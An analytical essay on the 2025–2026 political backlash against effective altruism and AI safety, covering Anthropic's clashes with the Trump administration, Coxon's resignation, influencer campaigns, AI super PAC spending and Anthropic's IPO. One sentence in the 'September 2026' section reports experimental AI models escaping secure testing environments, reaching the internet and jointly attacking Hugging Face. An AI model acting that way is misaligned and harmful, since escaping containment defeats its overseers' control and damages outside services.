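That October Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work, published a talk about his fear of what the technology might become. Sacks replied on 14 October with his accusation of regulatory capture. His complaint at that point was about business, and Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted him as saying that the company was damaging "the startup ecosystem." He soon added a cultural complaint, accusing the company of making "woke AI" and trying to force it on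 the public through regulatory capture, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

Evidence for one of these charges isn't evidence for the other. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had just helped to pass, deals with catastrophic risks, not a chatbot's political opinions. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and lending was a better example for Sacks. He argued that rules like these would push developers to build left-wing ideas into their models. But the Colorado law came out of worries about bias, which most EA work on AI had left to others.

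The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week after Sacks's first post, Amodei published a statement denying that the company's models were politically biased. He cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute, which had found Anthropic's main model less biased than most of its rivals. Sacks's charge had some basis, because researchers had repeatedly found that chatbots lean left on political questionnaires. But this was true of chatbots from most companies, so the research gave him no reason to single out Anthropic.

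The argument quickly became partisan. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic while Amodei aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. Sacks replied by bringing up Hoffman's funding of legal action against Trump, which had no bearing on whether Anthropic was right about AI.

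In November Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex." *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced the idea to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt attributed more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and concluded that the movement was "a top down one."

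The donors are real, and they have given enough to influence what politicians and reporters hear about AI. But the $1 billion includes technical research, so it is a poor measure of spending on publicity. To show that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports the same two figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. Weiss-Blatt's donors are an unlikely explanation for the low Dutch figure.

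Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and saw enormous potential in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, made a more damaging reply. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the dangers that EA's billionaires discuss. If he is right, the donors' billion dollars has had surprisingly little effect on the public.

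### The quarrel with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The company wouldn't let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use, and promised that the military's AI would not be "woke." Amodei refused to give up the two limits.

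Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. About an hour before it passed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "radical left, woke company." After the deadline, Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally keeps for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. In the same announcement, he accused Anthropic of using the rhetoric of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission," as Nolan and Forlini quote him.

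Hegseth had a reasonable objection to a software supplier setting limits that Congress hadn't, since an elected government answers to voters for how it fights and a supplier doesn't. Amodei answered that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could make surveillance far more intrusive before the law caught up. Accepting either of his points doesn't require any view about the far future, and civil libertarians in both parties have worried about mass surveillance for decades.

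That same night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Sam Altman said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The contracts were worded differently, and OpenAI had accepted the principle of any lawful use. But the two companies' stated positions were so close that EA is unlikely to have made Anthropic's unacceptable. Naming EA let Hegseth present a refusal over contract terms as the act of an ideological faction. A federal judge in San Francisco provisionally blocked the measures in March, seeing them as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand for now.

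### September 2026

Alarm about AI grew during the summer of 2026. OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their secure testing spaces, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had backed finding ways to "pace" development.

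On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which he had joined that summer after about three years at OpenAI. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) said he was worried about unsafe practices and about people underestimating what AI could do. He accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by 25 September.

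The counterattack began before any prominent politician joined in. On 10 September, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the affair had become "a lot more complicated."

On Saturday 12 September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), and share prices fell as the alarm spread. Trump said on Sunday that people who wanted to slow AI down were a negative force.

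On Monday Trump posted about AI six times. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to "the Global Warming Scam" and the investigation into his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel," and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported him, while Democrats called on Congress to act (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

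Trump's question is hard to reconcile with what Sacks had said a year earlier. Sacks thought Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it, while Trump thought regulation would ruin the company. That contradiction would weaken an argument about policy more than it would weaken an attack on Amodei's motives.

At about the same time, the Defense Department's technology office posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, who runs the office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian," Scribner reported. By Thursday, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing effective altruists as the campaign's chosen enemy. The department had been fighting Anthropic since the winter, although *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis,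 2026) called the slogan "seemingly unprompted."

Some officials still argued on security grounds. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, quoted the Pentagon's top AI officer dismissing calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament." That is a good objection if China wouldn't slow down too, and it doesn't depend on who funds AI safety.

### Who was posting?

Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. In a study published in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September, he examined whether the backlash was spontaneous. With help from AI tools, he used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling EA a "doomer cult," tying AI safety to the "woke left,"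 criticizing METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

Versions of these arguments had long existed, but Johnston found that each one spiked right after Coxon resigned. He thought Amodei's essay probably explained the sudden interest in METR.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to government or the industry. They included:

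- the White House
- the venture firm a16z
- Leading the Future, the super PAC that a16z helps to fund
- Innovation Council Action, another political group with industry ties
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors
- *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts

Johnston couldn't establish whether a handful of other commentators had links to the industry. He also found people who posted heavily and had no known ties to it, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger." A few were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who dismissed fears about AI as hype that helps the companies.

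The study is good evidence that people with a stake in AI worked hard to spread the backlash, but it doesn't show how much of the backlash they produced. Johnston looked for accounts pushing these arguments and didn't sample everyone talking about AI. If 100,000 people each posted one hostile remark about EA that month and 50 accounts linked to the industry posted 100 each, those 50 would be the most active accounts but would have written less than 5% of the posts. But accounts like the White House's have enormous audiences, so counting posts could understate their influence.

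The spike isn't proof of coordination either, since everyone was reacting to the same news. Payments to influencers would be stronger evidence. The sorting depended partly on AI tools, which can mistake a sincere objection for an attack. Johnston also wants the regulation that these accounts oppose, though he acknowledges that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism too.

### The critics' answer

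The critics say Johnston has the story backwards, and the alarm itself was the organized campaign. Foundation for Freedom Online published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) a week after Trump's posts. The foundation's leader, Mike Benz, worked in the State Department during Trump's first term and campaigns against online censorship. The report describes a cycle in which AI companies commission tests, safety groups publicize the frightening results, and philanthropists pay journalists to cover them. In its account, the resulting fear creates demand for more tests and gives more power to the people who run them.

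Its main link between AI safety and censorship is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to banning or restoring Trump's account. They included delaying posts by seven days and making readers watch instructional material and answer questions before they could see posts that broke the rules. In May 2023 OpenAI named Ovadya to a committee for a program that offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set AI's rules.

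A conservative who reads those proposals has good reason not to want Ovadya setting rules for chatbots. But he was one adviser to one program, and its stated aim was to give ordinary people more say. The foundation also objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether the group's tests are any good. The foundation has a much stronger complaint that investors in AI laboratories also support the institutions that assess them. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and a tester who depends on such investors may hesitate to publish bad news about the company.

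Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "AGI," attacked Coxon's story instead. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argued that Coxon was a believer before he worked on a frontier model. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken EA money. He also reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Good Ventures in 2022, though Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip." The EA careers group 80,000 Hours had long encouraged people to take jobs at the leading laboratories and change them from within.

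If Goertzel is right, readers who took Coxon for an ordinary programmer shocked by his own work were misled. His apparent change of heart then deserves less weight, because he may not have had one. This matters less for his warning, which Hubinger and Amodei largely shared. Goertzel himself thought the fear was "heartfelt," and Coxon reportedly quit two months before his shares in the company vested, which he probably wouldn't have done if he were only acting.

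### How left-wing is effective altruism?

The one solid fact supporting the charge is that about 70% of effective altruists in the survey placed themselves on the left. Nolan and Forlini add that some members favor open borders or consider gender a social construct, and that critics circulate these opinions online. But they also describe the movement as 75% white and nearly 69% male, with an average age of about 32. Leaning left is normal among young graduates, and many Democratic voters dislike what the right calls woke politics.

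Several of EA's best-known thinkers have publicly opposed that kind of politics. In 2021 Peter Singer helped start the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, where academics can publish under a pseudonym if they fear a backlash. Disability-rights activists have protested against his lectures for decades. EA also overlaps with the rationalists, an online community concerned with clear reasoning and the dangers of AI, many of whom are openly hostile to woke politics. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and gives a tenth of his income to charity, has criticized the social-justice movement for more than ten years.

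Some critics on the left regard effective altruism as reactionary. Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that EA and longtermism belong to a family of ideas descended from twentieth-century eugenics. That ancestry is weak evidence that the movement is reactionary, given that it buys bednets for children in Africa. They make a stronger case that talk of the far future distracts people from harm AI is already doing.

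Many of the objections from Torres, a former longtermist, are about money. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls the movement a "dangerous cult" and compares its leaders to televangelists. Torres says William MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote a book while he talked on television about giving away half his income. Torres also points to the historic mansion near Oxford that an EA organization bought for about $18.5 million. Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced EA because it justified their own wealth and power.

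These critics want almost the opposite of what Sacks wants, but they share his view of Anthropic. Torres calls the company "basically an EA organization" and fears the billions of dollars its shares will bring the movement. A network of rich donors who talk about saving humanity can look like a conspiracy of the left or of oligarchs, depending on whom the observer already distrusts.

### Did the label cause the hostility or spread it?

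The hostility does not seem to have started with dislike of left-wing politics, which was not the main complaint early on. The accelerationists who mocked EA in 2022 mostly objected to its caution, and the investors angry at OpenAI's directors in November 2023 called them zealots and amateurs. SB 1047 was introduced in the same month as Google's Gemini embarrassment, but the companies still fought the bill over liability, start-ups and open models. Sacks attacked Anthropic over regulation before he attacked it over wokeness. Andreessen may be an exception. He was already comparing alignment to censorship in June 2023, so dislike of left-wing politics could have been part of his reason from the beginning.

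Critics have linked even right-wing safety advocates to effective altruism. Humans First campaigns for careful AI regulation under Amy Kremer, an activist far from the cultural left whose organization held the permit for Trump's rally on 6 January 2021. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (May 2026) asked whether she might be the "witting or unwitting" conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Sacks dismissed the group as a censorship scheme by effective altruists to turn conservatives against the AI industry.

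Reporters can fairly examine the origins of Humans First. According to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, it began as a bipartisan coalition and then separated its left and right wings because the organizers thought the two sides used different political language. But conservative voters who worry about AI don't stop being conservative because an effective altruist had the idea for the campaign. If wokeness had been Sacks's real objection, he should have been able to accept a safety advocate like Kremer.

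Culture and party politics may better explain why Anthropic took most of the abuse. Trump attacked Amodei in particular, even though Musk had endorsed the same slowdown. But Amodei had spoken first, and Anthropic had spent the year in a dispute with the administration, so his supposed ideology may not have been the reason.

### Did it work?

The charge of being "woke" probably had little effect on public opinion. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and suggest that the attacks may have backfired. One poll taken afterward can't show that. The nearest earlier figure is from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, in which 61% said AI could threaten humanity's future. The two-point difference is meaningless because the polls used different wording, but the attacks don't seem to have made the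 public less afraid of AI.

Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works with Democrats, which suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week that September than in the previous year. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's posts all fell within that week, so nobody can say which of them people were responding to. The label was also weak propaganda because few Americans had heard of effective altruism, and anyone campaigning against it had to begin by explaining what it was.

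Something similar had already happened in New York. Alex Bores was far from the frontrunner in his primary when Leading the Future's spokesman called him a tool of the EA movement in November 2025. Weigel thought the attack had "missed" because it boosted Bores's campaign.

The "woke" label was more likely to sway Republican politicians, who have reason to fear opposing Trump, but its effect even on them is uncertain. Trump had given other reasons for rejecting a slowdown, above all the race with China, and Vance and Johnson would probably have backed him without the label. Earlier in 2026 Trump had also signed an order for some oversight of AI, which Kremer claimed as a win although it was weaker than she had wanted.

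## Who turned, who did not, and where did their money go?

Claims about what Silicon Valley thinks of effective altruism usually rest on a few famous people. The industry also includes chip makers, thousands of start-up founders and the employees of the AI laboratories, who have different stakes in how fast AI develops. Since 2025 some of these people have spent heavily on elections, and federal law requires them to disclose much of it. Their donations are easier to count than their opinions, though someone can fund opposition to AI regulation without disliking EA.

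### Investors and chip makers

A very small number of venture investors supplied most of the disclosed money against regulation. Leading the Future, the super PAC network launched in August 2025, wants light rules and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by Molly White, puts the network's disclosed donations at $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them, so these four people supplied about 93% of the total.

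Ron Conway, the investor whom some supporters of SB 1047 blamed for its veto, was one of the smaller donors to Leading the Future, giving $500,000 in October 2025. A year later Jay Carney, who works for him, said that Conway regretted giving the group anything (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). Conway is a major Democratic donor, and Hashim and Irwin think the network's partisan moves alienated people like him.

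Most venture capitalists gave Leading the Future nothing. They may have agreed with Andreessen and let him pay, or disagreed, or not cared. Some of them financed Anthropic, the best-known company on the other side. Shultz (2026) notes in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that its largest private investors reportedly include prominent Silicon Valley venture firms as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

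Chip makers have a more direct interest in fast AI development than most investors do, because every laboratory needs chips, whichever one wins. Chip stocks fell in September 2026 after Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down. But there is little evidence of what people in the chip business think about EA. The closest is that paid influencers seem to have promoted the China sales of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and its arguments for openly available models. That campaign suited Nvidia, but this doesn't show that Nvidia paid for it.

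### The laboratories and the start-ups

AI lab leaders are divided. Brockman helped to finance Leading the Future, and Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that he also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules. Sam Altman complained about EA in 2023, but in September 2026 he agreed with Amodei about slowing down. A month later he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

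Brockman's own employees seem to have changed his mind about giving more money to Leading the Future. He and his wife had promised the super PAC $50 million in total (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). At the end of September he told staff that he didn't intend to give the second $25 million because the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, attributes his decision to pressure from staff.

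By July seven OpenAI employees had already given more than $215,000, an average of about $31,000 each, to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter the network Brockman backed. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, describes the donors as researchers whose job is to study AI's risks, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

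The open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,000 laboratory employees backed finding ways to "pace" development, is broader evidence. The signers were still a minority. They came from several laboratories, and their number was only about a fifth of the staff at Anthropic alone, which had 5,300 employees by November, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). People who didn't sign may have disagreed or worried about their jobs. But many laboratory employees own shares that could lose value if development slowed, so a signature is fairly good evidence that the signer meant it.

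Start-up founders are the hardest group to judge. More than 130 of them signed Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047 in 2024, and the 2017 survey of founders found strong hostility to regulation, but neither recorded their views on EA. Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* lists the AI search company Perplexity and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among Leading the Future's backers. Founders' interests also conflict with one another. Those who build products on other companies' models want those models to be cheap and widely available, while those who sell safety testing would gain customers from stricter rules.

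There is clear evidence of a turn against EA among a few rich investors and at least one laboratory executive, and of resistance among laboratory staff. Anyone who claims to know what chip makers and founders generally think of EA is mostly guessing.

### The campaign against regulation

Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $60 million more than its super PACs have disclosed. Some of the difference may be pledges, such as the Brockmans' second $25 million. Some may have gone to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. In late 2025 Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override stricter state ones.

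Innovation Council Action, which also took part in the September 2026 backlash against AI safety, is another nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, links it to David Sacks. The investigation also provides evidence that people were paid to post, which the newsletter's September study of the backlash lacked.

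Philip Dowdell, who conducted the investigation, started from the links in influencers' posts on X. The links usually led to an article through a tracking address that recorded the influencer and the campaign. Several clues connected that address to Urban Legend, a marketing company popular on the right. Under the terms it used in 2023, the company paid influencers when a reader clicked, signed up or donated. Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers had likely been paid over more than a year to promote about two dozen AI campaigns. Most of the posts didn't say they were advertisements.

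Many of the promoted articles accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke," defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers." Only three were cautious about AI. One post was labeled as an advertisement, and it named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action. Urban Legend declined to comment.

This is good evidence that somebody paid for part of the hostility toward AI safety, but much weaker evidence of who did. Build American AI shares backers with Leading the Future, which Brockman helped finance, so it would be a strange client for articles calling OpenAI woke. Urban Legend probably had several clients with different aims. The campaigns had also been running for more than a year, so they can't alone explain the sudden increase in attacks that September.

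### The campaign for regulation

Public First began as a response to Leading the Future. Gizmodo reported that AI safety activists, Anthropic employees and donors loosely tied to EA had been discussing how to counter it, and joked about calling the new group "z16a", which is "a16z" with the letters swapped. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Public First. Like Leading the Future, it has one super PAC for Democrats and one for Republicans, along with a nonprofit, Public First Action, that can keep its donors secret.

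Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026. Sledge reports that the company barred the group from spending the donation on elections. That condition is weaker than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money for lobbying and advertising and have more of its other money left for candidates. The nonprofit said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, so $60 million had come from other donors. The group doesn't have to name them, so safety advocates who complain about secret money in politics also receive some.

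Other groups on this side have little to do with EA. Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' and professors' unions as well as AI employees. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together, which tried to damage Republicans politically over their closeness to the AI industry. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backed a group called You Can Push Back.

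Coefficient Giving, the largest funder linked to EA, makes grants to research and charity, not to candidates. AsiaOne reports that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the EA community. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion. Counting all $8 billion as AI safety lobbying would be wrong, because it includes charity such as bednets. But Coefficient Giving's research grants pay for many of the experts who advise politicians about AI, so leaving those grants out would understate the movement's influence.

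### Reading the totals

According to Gage's count in *The AI factions* (2026), the safety side had spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterm congressional elections as of 6 November, compared with its opponents' $27.9 million. Those totals depend heavily on what Gage counted and how.

Gage took the figures from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI. The tracker adds up independent expenditures, which are payments for or against a candidate that the candidate's campaign doesn't control. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that staff choose which committees to follow based on known ties to the AI industry, and that all the data comes from federal filings. Staff label each committee "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety." Gage found these labels too broad and regrouped the committees. The $27.9 million is spending by the "Tech Right." The $44.4 million combines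 spending by an "AI Safety" group, mainly Public First and its allies, with spending by "AI Populists" such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together.

The larger total is a poor measure of EA's money because it includes the populists, whose main concern, according to Gage, is who controls AI, not the technology itself. A teachers' union that wants to punish politicians for taking AI money is counted in the same total as Amodei, though it may have as low an opinion of EA as Andreessen does.

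The totals also exclude what the nonprofits spent on lobbying and issue advertisements, as well as all spending on state elections. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that a PAC backed by Meta had spent more than $1.2 million at the state level in Texas alone.

Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's spending at $37.6 million, nearly $10 million more than Gage's figure of $27.9 million for the whole Tech Right. Hashim and Irwin, who work for Transformer, had reported $28.4 million for Leading the Future three weeks before Gage's cutoff, so Gage's figure is probably incomplete or uses a narrower definition. The gap between the sides is therefore uncertain, and later filings could change it. It is safer to say that the safety side matched or exceeded its opponents' spending on candidates, which few people would have predicted when Leading the Future launched with a promised $100 million.

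### What the money bought

The two networks spent more on one Democratic congressional primary than on any other race. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second, but Leading the Future did not get a friendlier nominee, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

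After that, Leading the Future became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Most of Leading the Future's other general-election money went to safe seats, where a donor can back the winner without affecting the result.

Win rates are therefore misleading. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, demonstrated the problem with Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake boasted of winning about 92% of its races. It had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future's record in the primaries looks similarly impressive. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won theirs, with two still to be decided. The general election was a harder test, and Gage lists these results:

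| Network | Who was behind it | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won one in Florida and several in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Former Democratic campaign staff | All six politicians it opposed lost |
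| Guardrails Alliance | AI employees, teachers' and professors' unions | All five politicians it opposed lost |

Party seems to have mattered more than AI money did. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House that night, and nine of the ten politicians whom the last two groups in the table opposed were Republicans, so the table doesn't show that safety money works and industry money doesn't. (Both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio.) Public First's results are the most useful evidence, because it supported candidates of both parties for the same reason, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks supported opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

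Voters did care about AI. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But much of their anger was about jobs and the cost and nuisance of data centers. Leading the Future spent millions on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The Democrat who beat her, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline," an attack voters could understand without having heard of EA.

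### Three cases that don't fit neatly

Elon Musk moved right without turning against AI safety, so the political explanation fits him badly. The commercial explanation fits better, because he launched his AI company four months after signing the pause letter, and a pause would have given it time to catch up with OpenAI. He also backed SB 1047, which would have burdened OpenAI, a company he was suing. But the bill would have applied to his own company too, and a business that is behind has good reasons to resist rules that slow it down. His concern about AI safety predates the company, since he had helped to fund OpenAI when it was a small nonprofit. He may still have had a commercial motive, but his case shows that you can't predict which side someone will take just from their owning an AI company.

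Vinod Khosla, the Biden fundraiser who blamed EA for the OpenAI crisis, also fits the commercial explanation better than the political one, because the board had endangered his investment. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought the crisis had "set back the promise of artificial intelligence," so he may also have been angry about lost benefits to the public. His statements about EA from before the crisis would be better evidence. If he had already criticized the movement for years, his investment would explain less.

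Anthropic profits from AI and supports some regulation of it, which counts against the simplest commercial account, in which every AI company opposes rules. A more sophisticated version is the charge of regulatory capture, and White reports a similar suspicion in Citation Needed's *Networks*. The size of Anthropic's donations doesn't show whether its support for regulation is sincere or commercial. The $40 million is less than 0.003% of its $1.5 trillion valuation, so it could afford the donations with either motive. If a law raised that valuation by 0.01%, or $150 million, the gain would be almost four times the amount donated.

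Anthropic's conduct elsewhere is slightly better evidence of its motives. It asked for changes to SB 1047 that would also have helped its competitors, and it lost a large contract because it limited military use of its models. Neither fits well with a company that only wants to protect its profits, although the dispute with the Pentagon did win it admirers and probably some customers.

Anthropic's investors don't necessarily share its views. Google owns part of the company and opposed SB 1047. An investor can back a company for its products while hoping that its lobbying for regulation fails. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna do share Anthropic's concern about safety. In 2025 they moved their shares in the company into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit, their spokesperson told The New York Times. That removes the most obvious private motive, but if the nonprofit still holds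 the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The sale may give EA-linked causes far more money than they had before Silicon Valley began to turn against EA.

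The charitable money comes through three channels:

- **The company:** Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- **Employees:** Staff have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company will add up to three shares for each one they give. At $95 a share, these matching gifts would come to about $53 billion.
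- **The founders:** Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the sale price, that was $112 billion.

The first two channels together were worth about $144 billion on 23 November. If 1% of that reached causes linked to EA, they would receive $1.44 billion, more than the $1.25 billion that six EA-aligned grantmakers reportedly spent in 2025.

Nobody knows how much will reach them. Anthropic described the founders' pledges in its stock-market filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't said who will receive the money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." The early gifts have little to do with EA. Anthropic promised $50 million to Bay Area charities, and the first recipients include a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters'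 toy program. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at least one founder would give to Trump Accounts, the president's savings program for children.

There are still good reasons to expect some of the money to go to EA. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalled getting to know Amodei on a car ride they spent discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Shultz, a critic of the movement, describes a 2010 blog post in which Amodei weighed giving $10,000 to fight tuberculosis in adults against giving it to vaccinate children in Africa. In 2023 Amodei said he wasn't an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it." A former employee remembered an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity, and he wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer (Stock, 2026, *Effective Altruism's big payday*).

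Stock doubts that the donors will remain so generous, because people who reason about the greatest good can often convince themselves that it requires their own comfort. Scharpf objects to how they made the money. Anthropic devoted more than 90 pages of its filing to warning that AI could be catastrophic, while selling shares in a company that builds it. Anthropic usually answers that careful people should be among those developing the most advanced AI. That argument may be right, but it is convenient for people who have just become billionaires by following it.

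The flotation makes it hard to argue that the industry as a whole turned against EA. Google, Amazon and leading venture firms had paid for the growth of the company most closely associated with the movement, and thousands of other investors then bought its shares. They weren't endorsing EA, and some of them may detest it, but the founders' ideas didn't stop them from investing. They did so even though they had seen from FTX and the OpenAI crisis what could go wrong when people with EA ties ran a company.

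It also gives safety advocates a new conflict of interest. Each time Anthropic's share price falls by a dollar, the company's fund and its employees' pledges lose about $1.6 billion. A strict law or a long pause could reduce these future donations by many times that, so the people who hope to receive them have a financial reason to prefer mild rules. The founders' pledges are exposed to the same risk. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued them in October at about $32 billion less than they were worth at the flotation. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares.

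## Was the target effective altruism or AI safety as a whole?

Anthropic works on AI safety and has close ties to effective altruism, so hostility toward the company doesn't show which of the two its critics dislike. The treatment of people and groups with only one of these traits is better evidence. Critics who objected to EA itself should also have attacked its malaria and farm-animal charities, while critics who objected to AI safety should have attacked people like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who didn't get their worries about AI from EA. If the industry was equally hostile to groups with neither trait, it must have had some other reason.

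| | Works on AI safety | Works on something else |
|---|---|---|
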